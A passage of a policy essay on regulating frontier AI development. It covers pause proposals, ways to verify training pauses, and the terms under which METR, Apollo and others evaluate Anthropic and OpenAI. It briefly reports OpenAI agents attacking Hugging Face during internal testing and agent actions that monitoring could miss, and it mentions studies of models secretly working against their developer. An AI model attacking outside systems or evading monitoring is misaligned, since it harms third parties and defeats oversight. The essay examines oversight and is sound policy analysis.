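2. Government agencies or licensed private testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
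3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety cannot go into training or use.

The early assessment is the most useful change. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them. The fifth part is the least developed. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and Kaplan's objections to a limit on pretraining loss show how hard it is to choose one.

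Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law, and developers to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with it. He concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Some politicians find his approach too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

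### Can the regulator be trusted?

One fear is that a government would use the power to block models for political ends. Tech Trenches cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who called Amodei's September proposal unrealistic and mostly a route to political control of AI. The Fable 5 order gives this fear some support. It took effect immediately, for a reason the company disputed, under a law with no published standard for how dangerous a model has to be to justify an order. A new law could do better by requiring written reasons and deadlines, as the FDA does for clinical holds, and by allowing appeals to a court.

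The opposite fear is that the regulator would be too weak. Amodei wants independent audits of the risk reports, and thezvi asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough. thezvi also doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company could not game. Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework written for SB 53 and its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A legal duty to test models has a similar problem, because the main laboratories already test theirs and the duty would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

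Companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. Six weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, Politico reported on a much milder draft bill that Anthropic had been taking to lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could act only on an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

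Hardly any of the 2026 pauses would have met that standard. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and no report puts its cost near $1 billion. The government would have struggled to persuade a judge that the Fable 5 bypass was about to cause damage on that scale. Evaluators who found an imminent threat would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

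The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while the essay proposes that states go further. According to Tech Trenches, an Anthropic policy lead said shortly after the draft became public that the company would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, argues that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight whatever its essays propose. Anthropic called the draft's policies sensible. Requiring a judge's approval has merit because it makes a politically motivated shutdown harder. But the billion-dollar threshold protects the developer far more than the public, and the essay has no bill text or sponsor to show which version Anthropic will fight for.

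The burden on newcomers would depend partly on which models the waiting period covered, which the reported proposals leave open. If it applied to any model much better than the developer's previous one, a company catching up with Anthropic would have to wait at almost every step. If it applied only to models better than any already on the market, the company would face no waiting period until it caught up.

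### How would an outsider know?

Anyone can check a full production pause. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5, every customer could see that it was gone and, 19 days later, that it was back. A rollback is harder to confirm. Outsiders could ask the model the same questions every day and look for a sudden change in its answers, but a change in the developer's instructions to the model could have the same effect.

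Pauses in training or internal use leave no public evidence. Tech Trenches doubts Anthropic's pretraining dates and points out that Amodei's November essay describes no check on the 14-day wait and no log of the jobs involving a new model. Someone with access to the company could examine four kinds of evidence.

Dates are the simplest to check. A company could file its training schedule with an evaluator each quarter, before it has decided on any delay. If it wanted to keep the schedule secret, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if the text changed. Months later it could reveal the schedule and prove that it was the original. A company could still write down an early date it never meant to keep, but several schedules would show whether its dates are usually realistic.

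Computing records are harder to fake, because pretraining a frontier model occupies many chips for weeks. But an auditor needs the records of individual jobs, including how many chips each one used and for how long, because a secret training run can be too small to detect from the total. Suppose a company runs a million chips and secretly uses 50,000 of them to train a model for 60 days. That is 5% of its computing over the period, and an auditor whose estimate of the total could be off by 5% could miss it.

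An evaluator could sample access logs to check whether staff left a paused model alone, or used it only for permitted work. If 2% of 10,000 jobs during a waiting period broke the rule, checking 150 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator would need to read what each sampled job did, because a researcher can label capabilities work as safety work. The logs also have to be complete, because a sample cannot include unlogged work, such as the agent actions that OpenAI's monitoring could have missed.

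The last kind is the evidence for restarting, which consists of the restart test as the company wrote it before or during the pause, the results, and the names of those who approved the decision. An outsider who sees only the results can't tell whether the company lowered the standard so that the system would pass.

An outside reviewer can find weak reasoning if it has access to a company's risk report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. If Anthropic had used that report to justify restarting a paused system, METR could have published its objection, but Anthropic would still have made the decision.

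### What the evaluators may see

An embedded evaluator could examine all four kinds of evidence if the company allowed it. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

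Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

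OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms are much narrower, as thezvi details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
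| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether monitoring would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
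| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the same article, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

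According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

The complaint about Slack matters for checking a pause because messages between engineers would show whether a team really stopped or carried on under another project name. More broadly, thezvi writes that none of the four OpenAI assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety rules and commitments. METR's role at Anthropic does cover practices, so METR could check whether any forbidden work was done during the 14 days. No outsider has that task at OpenAI.

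Anthropic and OpenAI also decide which evaluators to admit and on what terms, whereas banks don't pick their examiners. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked METR's findings could still give it less access next time.

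### METR's November study

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows that an outsider can learn a lot from inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. The study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models.

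The estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is relative to its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause. It saw no obstacle that would clearly halt progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

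Anthropic's published estimate of the pace, from the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. Including newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Anyone relying on public releases would therefore have underestimated the pace, which is an argument for giving evaluators access to models before release.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

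thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, an outsider noticed that the company had crossed a threshold without announcing it. But only Anthropic can decide whether the threshold has been crossed and what to do about it.

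The public cannot check her reading or METR's, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted the criticism in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

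His argument is a reasonable one against publishing the evidence, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make a pause elsewhere less likely. It is much weaker against showing the full evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy, as banks do with their examiners. The regulator could confirm the dates, computing records and logs of a pause and publish only its conclusion. Amodei's bill would have to give the regulator the right to see that evidence.
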